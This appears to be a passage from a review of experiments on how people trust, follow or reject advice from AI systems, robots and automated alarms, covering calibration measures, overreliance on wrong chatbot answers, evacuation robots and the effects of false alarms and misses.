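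Questionnaires usually ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Some researchers repeat the questionnaires to track changes in trust. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations*, for example, models the trust that 53 participants reported over several weeks of a visual search task. To test calibration, researchers also need to vary the AI's reliability and check whether trust rises and falls with it.

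Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, studied trust and performance with a simulated robot. Their analysis covers 202 online participants, only three of whom had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Each participant carried out three missions and searched eight buildings in each. The robot entered a building first and reported that it was safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took time to put on and take off, but a participant who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation, and the team had to restart the mission.

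One experiment used a robot that judged whether buildings were safe. One version never made a mistake. Another had a faulty camera and was right about 80 percent of the time, and its only mistakes were calling dangerous buildings safe. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability at 6.46 for the perfect version and 5.05 for the error-prone one. Trust was appropriately lower for the less reliable robot, but no point on the scale corresponds to 80 percent reliability, so researchers can't tell whether 5.05 was too high or too low. They can avoid this problem by asking people to estimate a machine's reliability in percent. To test calibration case by case, they need a rating for each recommendation so they can compare the ratings of correct and wrong ones.

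Wang and colleagues also recorded the acceptance rate, which they called compliance. The robots came in four styles. Some gave only a verdict, and others added sensor readings or a statement of confidence. Average compliance was between 83.9 and 86.6 percent for every style when the perfect and error-prone robots were pooled. The table below shows the results for the error-prone robot alone. Its last two columns are estimates from the error formula in the previous section, with q set to 0.8.

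| What the error-prone robot added | Compliance | Correct decisions | Correct advice accepted (h) | Wrong advice accepted (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.2% | 71.9% | 79% | 56% |
| Readings from two sensors | 77.0% | 74.0% | 82% | 58% |
| Readings from three sensors | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93% | 36% |
| Its confidence | 84.6% | 91.9% | 98% | 32% |

Compliance did not differ significantly between the styles, but correct decisions differed significantly between the two upper rows and the two lower ones. With the more helpful styles, participants accepted more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, and these changes partly cancel out in the compliance rate.

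### Predicting compliance from a questionnaire or a first choice

If trust shapes behaviour, a trust questionnaire should predict who will follow a machine's advice. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) tested this in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, using the data from Wang and colleagues and from two later experiments with similar robots. They used the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a popular set of 12 questions about people in general, such as whether most keep their promises. Its creators developed it for online shopping and validated it against people's stated intentions rather than their behaviour.

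Gurney and colleagues compared the questionnaire with measures of early behaviour. The simplest was whether the participant followed the robot's very first recommendation.

| Participants | Later buildings | Extra compliance if they followed the first recommendation | Extra compliance per point on the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online participants | 23 | 8.6 points | None detectable |
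| 53 West Point cadets | 119 | 4.3 points | None detectable |
| 148 online participants | 44 | 11.5 points | −5.2 points |

In the last group, people who scored as more trusting on the questionnaire complied less, the opposite of what would be expected. Their scores also didn't predict the first choice in any of the experiments. What people in the last group did just after the robot's first mistake was a better predictor. Those who followed its next recommendation complied 18.7 points more often over the remaining 38 buildings.

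Early behaviour predicted later compliance better than the questionnaire did, but not strongly. In the first experiment, the version of the robot that participants worked with explained 42 percent of the variation in their later compliance, and adding their first choice raised this only to 45 percent. Among the cadets, who met a different robot in each mission, compliance over the whole first mission did not predict later compliance. The comparison also involved only one questionnaire, about trust in other people, and one about the robot itself might predict better. Predicting compliance is also not the same as predicting good judgment, because a participant who always follows the robot is easy to predict but will enter every building that it wrongly calls safe.

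Another weakness of post-task questionnaires is that participants' own results may influence their ratings. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed ratings from 199 and 159 participants in two of the robot experiments. The researchers had scripted the robot's recommendations, so people with the same version did better or worse only because of their own choices. Among participants with the same version and the same level of compliance, those who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra correct choice. The evidence for ratings of ability and integrity was weaker and less consistent.

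Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about the outcome influence their view of the robot. But the finding is a correlation in data from experiments run for another purpose, so people's view of the robot could also have affected the outcome. Those who thought the robot was on their side may have read its reports more carefully and chosen better.

### What can distort the results

Reporting agreement separately for correct and wrong advice does not remove coincidental matches. Schemmer and colleagues imagine an AI that gives ten correct and ten wrong recommendations to a person who would get ten of the 20 cases right alone. If the task has two options and eight of the person's ten right answers fall on cases the AI also gets right, the person will match eight of the ten correct recommendations and eight of the ten wrong ones without looking at any of them. A researcher could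 report that the person accepted 80 percent of the wrong advice, although the advice had no effect.

Answer-first experiments avoid this mistake, but the denominators of their measures change with the person's skill. Suppose the person in the 100-question example takes a course and can now correctly answer, without advice, 16 of the 24 questions on which they used to switch to the right advice, while behaving as before on all the others. Their rate of switching to right advice falls from 24 out of 32 (75 percent) to 8 out of 16 (50 percent), although their final answer to every question is the same. This effect can distort comparisons between novices and experts, or between people before and after training.

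The denominators of these rates can also be very small. A participant in the hotel experiment who was right about 55 percent of the time would have had only four or five cases in which their own answer was right and the advice was wrong. Changing one of those answers would shift the participant's rate by 20 to 25 points.

Researchers often make the advice wrong far more often than it would be in real use, because otherwise they would need a great many trials to observe enough errors. This affects how often participants should accept the advice. In the hotel experiment, participants were right slightly more often than the AI, so those who could not judge its advice did best to keep their own answers. If the AI had been right 86 percent of the time, the same reluctance to switch would have made participants much less accurate than the AI. Assuming that people's mistakes are unrelated to the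 AI's, participants with the verdict-only group's rates would have been right about 65 percent of the time, 21 points less than the AI alone. Participants might have switched more often if the AI had given them better advice, but the experiment cannot show whether they would.

The stakes in these experiments are low. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer, so a participant with a perfect score earned €0.96 more than one who got half the reviews right. Wang and colleagues paid everyone $10. People may check advice less carefully for such sums than they would if a mistake could injure someone.

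Even within an experiment, some errors can have worse consequences than others. The robot's human partner loses a little time by wearing gear in a safe building, but has to restart the mission after entering a dangerous one without it. Wang and colleagues remark that the sensible, cautious response to a robot with a faulty camera was to wear the gear every time. A participant who did so would reject every correct report that a building was safe, which would count as disuse under all the measures above.

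Participants may also be unable to check the advice. In the robot task they could not look into a building before choosing, so they could discover a mistake only from the robot's reports. They could learn from two sensors' readings that the camera was unreliable, but not whether there was a gunman in the next building. A third sensor, a microphone that picked up friendly or suspicious conversation, gave them something to compare with the camera's readings. In the hotel experiment people could read the whole review but did little better than chance.

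Tejeda Lemus and colleagues partly attribute their participants' good use of the AI to the fact that most people can recognise a bear or an oven even in a distorted photograph. They also credit the feedback after every image and the need to state their confidence. In image sorting, someone who can see the bear will notice a wrong label whether or not the AI's mistakes have a pattern. The claim by Schemmer and colleagues, following the human factors researcher Talone, that people can detect only systematic errors and not random ones is therefore too strong for such tasks. It does hold for people who depend on the machine for everything they know about a case. Experiments on these people measure their willingness to accept its advice, and are a poor guide to how supervisors behave when they can look at a gauge or redo a calculation.

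## How often non-experts follow AI and robot recommendations

In the hotel-review experiment, participants changed a right answer to follow wrong advice 28 percent of the time. In other experiments, people with no more training have followed wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things and partly because the tasks differ.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

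*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, some in a university laboratory and some online. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

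Participants with access to AI could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked or not at all. They did not know that its instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants had a chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. They followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of all the problems for which the chatbot would have given it, including those on which they didn't consult the chatbot.

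Accepting wrong advice did not always turn a right answer into a wrong one. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the problems. People with it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when its answer was wrong, so wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems. If the chatbot made a difference only when people consulted it, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the problems where they did. On balance, participants would have been right without the chatbot in about a third of the cases where they accepted wrong advice. In the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway, often with the same obvious answer. By the same calculation, accepting right advice corrected a mistake about half the time.

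Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The follow rates alone do not establish this, because participants may have reached many of the wrong answers on their own. The confidence ratings are better evidence. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people without it, and those who received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

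In the other two experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed problem, which served as a baseline. In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. In the third, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. The follow rates in the table count only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot.

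| Experiment and group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: everyone with the chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

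People under time pressure followed less of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice, though the change in the gap between the two could be chance (p = 0.10). The deadline made rejections less useful. In an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and found the right answer in only 6 percent of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than other participants. In another 14 percent, they rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong.

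People who received both payment and feedback were better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed slightly more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear whether people tried harder because of the money or had learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong. Even these participants followed wrong advice more often than not when they consulted the chatbot. Across all problems where the chatbot was wrong, they answered correctly 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent on the problem they had to solve alone.

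### Advice that is nearly always wrong

Most experiments on advice force participants to choose an answer, although people who do not know an answer can often say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 online participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always answered these questions wrongly. In the first experiment the model replied live, and in the others participants saw one of three answers it had given earlier.

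In the conditions without payment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. The accuracy figures count "I don't know" as not correct, so they don't show how many more wrong answers people gave. In one experiment, people without AI answered 28 percent of the questions correctly and 41 percent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. People with AI answered 10 percent correctly and 88 percent wrongly, and declined only 2 percent. The additional wrong answers came both from questions people would otherwise have answered correctly and from questions they would otherwise have declined.

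Marcoccia and colleagues did not report how many answers matched the advice, but participants' final accuracy is some evidence of it. Under the study's scoring key, one or two of the 18 stored AI answers were acceptable (for example, that a turtle was green, or that the football uniform was white with blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score between 6 and 11 percent. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically beside each question, unpaid participants scored 7 percent, as one would expect if they copied nearly all of it.

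Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those who could choose whether to consult the AI did so less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4. The incentives raised accuracy with AI by five to seven points, but it remained well below that of people without AI. One experiment reminded people of the stakes at every question. Under its payment rule, participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents on average and those without it about 3 cents.

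The model was usually wrong and its advice gave participants almost no knowledge, so the experiments can rule out a harmless reason for the fall in "I don't know" responses. When an AI is usually right, people may decline to answer less often simply because they now know more answers. The experiments show that fluent advice is enough to make people commit to an answer, and that they do not reliably notice when the advice is wrong.

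The experiments also cannot measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, because the model they used was almost never right. The fall from 27.5 to 9.2 percent does not estimate AI's general effect on people's accuracy, since the questions were of a kind this model gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were frequently correct on the same questions, though all three failed on the hardest. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers to the same degree.

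They go further and argue that the result "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". But participants had no way of knowing at the start that the tool was unreliable, and they received no feedback that would have told them. Someone who expects an AI to know more about films than they do may sensibly follow it and be wrong six times in a row. People who get feedback on repeated advice from a consistently wrong model are in a different position.

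### Rejecting advice that is better than one's own answer

People also reject good advice, sometimes for reasons unrelated to its quality. Almog (2025, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*) tested whether people use AI less when someone will see how much they used it. In an answer-first experiment, 220 online participants sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85 percent of the time and might occasionally miss an image that looked easy to a person.

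All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was right. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would compare their use of the AI with the average. Nothing else was at stake, and the researcher was a stranger they had no reason to expect to meet again.

| | No review of AI use | Review of AI use |
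|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, out of rounds where the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Right before seeing the advice | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The first row is lower than the second because it also counts the rounds in which the AI agreed with people from the start. Almog did not report separate switching rates for right and wrong advice, but the accuracy figures show that people rejected the AI's advice too often, because anyone who always switched to its answer would have been right 85 percent of the time.

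Across all rounds, the prospect of a review lowered switching to the AI's answer by 4.5 percentage points and final accuracy by 2.7 points. Dividing 2.7 by 4.5 shows that in the extra rounds in which people kept their own answer, the AI's answer would have been right about 60 percentage points more often. Almog assumes that the AI was right in 85 percent of these rounds and concludes that people were right in only about 25 percent. The true figure may be lower, since an AI that is right 85 percent of the time overall is right less often when it contradicts the person. Both measured effects have wide margins of error, so the 60-point gap is a rough estimate.

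Expecting a review led participants to reject more good advice, but those without this social pressure also relied on their own judgment too often, which lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points. They kept their own answer over the AI's in about 12 percent of all rounds, and in those rounds the AI was right about 34 percentage points more often than they were.

The mechanism is plausible but uncertain. More people in the review group said they were uncomfortable about the call (42, against 27 in the other group), and fewer strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI. In an exploratory analysis, almost all of the effect came from participants who were not white, a result that needs testing in a larger sample. People who dislike video calls probably declined to take part, so the effect on the wider public could be larger. At work, where colleagues and managers know one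 another, people might care more about appearing to do the job themselves, or they might follow the AI more to avoid looking hostile to new technology.

### Robots in a fire drill and a drone simulation

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes one of the best-known experiments on following robots, a mock emergency. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm.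 When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to enter.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. Another 16 people took part in smaller follow-up tests with more obvious failures. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit, which means that 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up tests followed it. Some people followed the robot's directions even when it pointed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

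The volunteers knew one way out, the one they had just come in by, but could not check the robot's exit before setting off. Following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake, because it pointed towards a real exit and there was smoke in the hallway they had used. The evidence of misuse from the dark room is much stronger, but it comes from only a few people.

The same laboratory got a very different result in a virtual maze. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online participants before each of two rounds whether they wanted a robot to guide them to the exit. After a round in which the robot took a roundabout route or stopped where there was no exit, the share who reported trusting it fell by 53 percent, and people who reported trust were much more likely to choose the robot. The people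 in the smoke-filled building faced what looked like a real emergency and had a robot in front of them, whereas those in the maze decided in advance, at a keyboard, whether to have a guide. The Georgia Tech researchers guessed that the robot in the building had become an "authority figure", but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

In a later evacuation experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm again went off without warning and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. Of the 112 participants, 95.28 percent followed it, though this count must have left some people out, because no whole number out of 112 gives that percentage. The robot had given people no reason to doubt it, so the result does not show whether they would notice bad directions.

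Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a robot that gave random advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. They answered, heard the robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Over 12 rounds, the robot disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children.

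| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol was gone and nobody told them after a round whether they had been right. They could rely only on their memory of a brief image.

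With only two options, a robot that contradicts a person is right exactly when the person is wrong, so the averages in the table should show how often people followed good and bad advice. If people in the laboratory were as accurate before disagreements as in general, they changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad, because they half-remembered the symbol. The same calculation for the online experiment gives 70 and 62 percent. That conflicts with the statistical model in Holbrook and colleagues, in which people in both experiments were more likely to change wrong answers, so the online split is unclear. In both experiments, random advice lowered accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points when it contradicted people.

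All these robot experiments predate current AI models. Their age matters less than it would in a test of the machines themselves, because a script or a hidden person controlled the robots in the fire and drone experiments. However, how much people expect a machine to know may have changed since then.

### Why the rates differ

The switch fraction allows a direct comparison of the answer-first experiments.

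| Task | Right before advice | Advice right | Switched when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, verdict only | 55.5% | 50% | about 29% |
| Drone mission, laboratory | 72.1% | 50% | 58.3% |
| Drone mission, online | 65.0% | 50% | 67.3% |
| Blurred photographs, AI use under review | 47.3% | 85% | 71.8% |
| Blurred photographs, no review | 46.8% | 85% | 78.7% |

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. People switched most often on the blurred photographs, where they were wrong more than half the time. They also switched more often in the online drone experiment than in the laboratory one, where people did better on their own. Difficulty doesn't explain the hotel review results, since people did little better than chance on the reviews but seldom switched.

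People's confidence in their own answer may affect whether they follow a recommendation more than the answer's accuracy does. In the laboratory drone experiment, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online figures were almost the same. When an image is blurred or a symbol has vanished, people can easily tell that they are guessing. A hotel review is easy to read, so readers can form a firm opinion about its honesty even if they have little ability to judge it. That would explain the low switching rate in the hotel experiment, but this is a conjecture that the experiment did not test.

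By contrast, people who thought more highly of the machine followed it more. Participants in the online drone experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and those who saw a larger gap switched more. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people with more trust in AI followed more wrong advice. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed less wrong advice in that study's first experiment, but not in its second.

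The ability to check advice helps only if people use it. Anyone can test the claim that the ball costs 10 cents by adding up the prices, yet people who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers. In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and told similar animals apart. They also followed wrong recommendations, even on tasks that they usually got right without help. By contrast, participants in the drone experiments followed random advice because they had nothing to check it against. A follow rate does not separate these two kinds of error, which call for different remedies.

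Real stakes seem to make people more selective about the advice they accept, but the effect of imagined stakes is less clear. Small payments reduced the use of wrong advice about films, and payments with feedback reduced it for the puzzles. The threat of killing children in a simulation did not stop people from changing their answers to match random advice, but it made them less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. That is a sensible response to unequal consequences, but an acceptance rate that combines both kinds of switch hides it.

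The form of the advice also affects how often people follow it, but usually not how well they choose when to follow it. In the experiments by Suresh and colleagues, people who received information about the AI's training data, design and performance followed both right and wrong recommendations more often. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself, even when the explanation was uninformative. The reconnaissance robots' sensor readings and confidence ratings did help people choose better, because they gave them information about the case at hand.

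A humanlike appearance matters much less. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 68 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65 percent of those with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

### Is it reasonable to follow the machine?

It can be reasonable to follow an adviser who usually knows better, even though the advice will sometimes be wrong. Shaw and Nave accept this in principle, writing that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the work from their university, also says that deferring to a more accurate AI "may be entirely rational".

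The first experiment supports the defence of following AI advice more than the word "surrender" suggests. The chatbot was set up to be wrong about half the time, far more often than participants had reason to expect. If its right and wrong answers were equally common, people with the chatbot would have solved about 51 percent of the problems, compared with 46 percent for people without it, so following its advice did not lower their accuracy on average.

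The defence is weaker for the participants who received payment and feedback. They solved 64.2 percent of the problems alone and 63.3 percent with the chatbot available, so the chatbot no longer helped them. They could also see from the feedback that its answers were often wrong. But they chose when to consult it, and may have done so mostly on problems they could not solve. On those problems, a chatbot that is right half the time could still be more accurate than their own answers.

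Twelve rounds gave participants in the drone experiments too little evidence to infer from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so. A robot that is right 85 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the person's, will disagree with someone who is right 72 percent of the time in about a third of the rounds, or four out of 12. The random robot disagreed in six. A good robot would disagree in six or more about one time in five, so even a participant who counted carefully would have had little reason to reject the random one. Participants also had no evidence that the robot was better than they were, but they assumed it was. For those who felt they were guessing between two options, even a slight belief in the robot's ability was reason enough to switch.

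Participants who earn nothing for a right answer may sensibly skip the effort of adding up the price of a bat and a ball, but the same habit would be complacent in a supervisor when a miss has serious consequences and a check takes ten seconds. These experiments cannot show that people would carry the habit into supervisory work, but they suggest that paying people small sums for right answers only partly breaks it.

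The defence also justifies people's choices but not their confidence. Someone who knows the answers to a quarter of the film questions loses little by trying an AI of unknown quality, but that doesn't justify a confidence of 76 out of 100 in answers of which one in ten is right. Overconfidence matters as soon as errors are penalised. If a right answer wins 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, answering is worthwhile only when one is more likely right than wrong, and overconfident people will answer when they should decline.

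The same standard counts against people who reject good advice. Almog's participants knew that they were struggling with the photographs and that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. They could see the images themselves, which is a reason to overrule the AI sometimes, but those who kept their own answers did so in the wrong cases. People who expected a review rejected even more advice. That may have been reasonable in another sense, if they cared more about what a stranger thought of them than about a small chance of losing $5. A better AI would not remove that motive, so an employer who wants accurate decisions would have to change what people expect others to think of them.

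## Missed faults and false alarms in monitoring tasks

An aid that sounds an alarm only when it detects a fault is silent most of the time, unlike a chatbot or a vehicle recommender. Its supervisor has to interpret the silence as well as the alarms.

The aid can give a false alarm, which is a warning when nothing is wrong, or a miss, which is a failure to warn of a real fault. Without a better detector, designers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the alarm sounds on weaker evidence, the aid catches more faults but also gives more false alarms.

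### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, set out the distinction mentioned earlier between compliance with an alarm and reliance on silence. Meyer's example, according to the summary *Conceptual issues study dynamic hazard warnings*, is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who sees the warning and deals with the ice is complying, and one who sees no warning and leaves the engine gauges alone is relying on silence. (The robot experiments described earlier used "compliance" more broadly, for following any of the robot's reports.)

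False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because people start to doubt the alarm and respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because people have reason to doubt that no alarm means no fault. They then check the gauges more often and have less attention for other work. If compliance and reliance are independent, each type of error should affect only one of them.

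### When faults are rare

Suppose an aid checks a machine 1,000 times, and a fault is present in 10 of those checks. The aid detects 90 percent of faults and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Silence | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The aid is right on 900 of 1,000 occasions, so it is 90 percent reliable, but only one in 12 of its alarms is true. The odds of a fault are 1 to 99 before the aid responds. It gives an alarm on 90 percent of occasions with a fault and 10 percent of those without, so an alarm multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 11. When the aid gives no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 1 to 891.

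Ignoring most of these alarms is not always a mistake. Someone who acts on all of them makes 99 commission errors and one omission error, while someone who acts on none makes 10 omission errors. Acting on all of them is better only if missing a fault does more than 11 times as much harm as responding needlessly. This is true for an engine fire, but probably not for a printer that is low on ink.

Supervisors can often check the gauge before acting. Checking after every alarm finds one fault per 12 checks, while checking every time the aid stays silent takes 892 checks to find the one fault it missed. A supervisor with limited time should therefore check after alarms and rarely otherwise, even though most alarms are false. A researcher who records only that someone acted on few alarms cannot tell whether that person neglected a useful aid or checked the gauge and correctly did nothing.

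The aid would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 percent instead of 10 percent for half its alarms to be true while it still caught nine faults. But if faults were present half the time, nine in ten of the original aid's alarms would be true. Experimenters usually make faults common to collect enough data, so alarms from the same detector deserve much more trust in the laboratory than at work.

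### Effects of false alarms and misses on behaviour

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. They asked 32 undergraduates to keep a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge designed to be hard to read. The students had to combine the thousands on one scale with the hundreds on another, compare the result with a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, and press a button if the value left that range. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a fault.

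One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60 percent. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect. The table shows how often the students agreed with the aid.

| Aid | True alarm | False alarm | Correct silence | Miss |
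|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Misses had the predicted effects. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to true alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid (0.37 and 0.41 seconds), so their compliance did not suffer. But they didn't trust the aid when it was silent. They caught 95 percent of the faults it missed, but also reported a fault on 18 percent of the trials in which it was correctly silent.

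False alarms slowed the response to true alarms to 1.69 seconds, probably because students read the gauge before pressing the button. They also affected steering, which the prediction does not allow for. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a fault, so students using it could safely ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded, yet even before any alarm they steered worse than students with the perfect aid. Their average steering error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid, but this difference could be due to chance.

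Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. They suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people lose trust in the whole aid. They also suggest that students read the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, and the design of the experiment makes this quite likely. The aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students could be almost certain that an alarm was coming, and it might well be false, so they had good reason to read the gauge in advance even if they fully trusted the aid to sound whenever there was a fault. They would have had less reason to do so with an aid that seldom sounded.

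Evidence from eye movements is also open to both readings. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), participants flew a simulated uninhabited aircraft and searched the ground while an aid monitored its systems. The aid's misses drew their gaze away from the search, and its false alarms made them slower to shift their attention to the gauges after an alert. Wickens and colleagues considered this consistent with Meyer's distinction. Dixon and colleagues later pointed out that frequent false alarms had also drawn attention towards the gauges, which under that distinction would be expected from misses, but that the experiment had too little statistical power to settle the question.

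The 2006 experiment also shows that reliability and acceptance are poor indicators of how many errors people make. Each trial required one answer, so an aid's silence can count as a recommendation. The two aids were equally reliable, but the rates in the table imply that students agreed with the false-alarm-prone aid on 70 percent of trials and made errors on about 18 percent. Students with the miss-prone aid agreed with it on only 53 percent of trials and made errors on about 11 percent.

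### Two founding experiments

The classic evidence on missed faults comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which tested 40 people in two experiments. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes what appears to be the first experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults steered with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a computer monitored four gauges. There were 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes. Normally a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

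The computer's reliability was constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for some and 9 of every 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it switched between these two levels every 10 minutes. The constant and variable groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first 10 minutes. After that, the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the computer missed, and their detection rate soon passed 80 percent, while the constant group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting faults, and the constant group improved but did not catch up.

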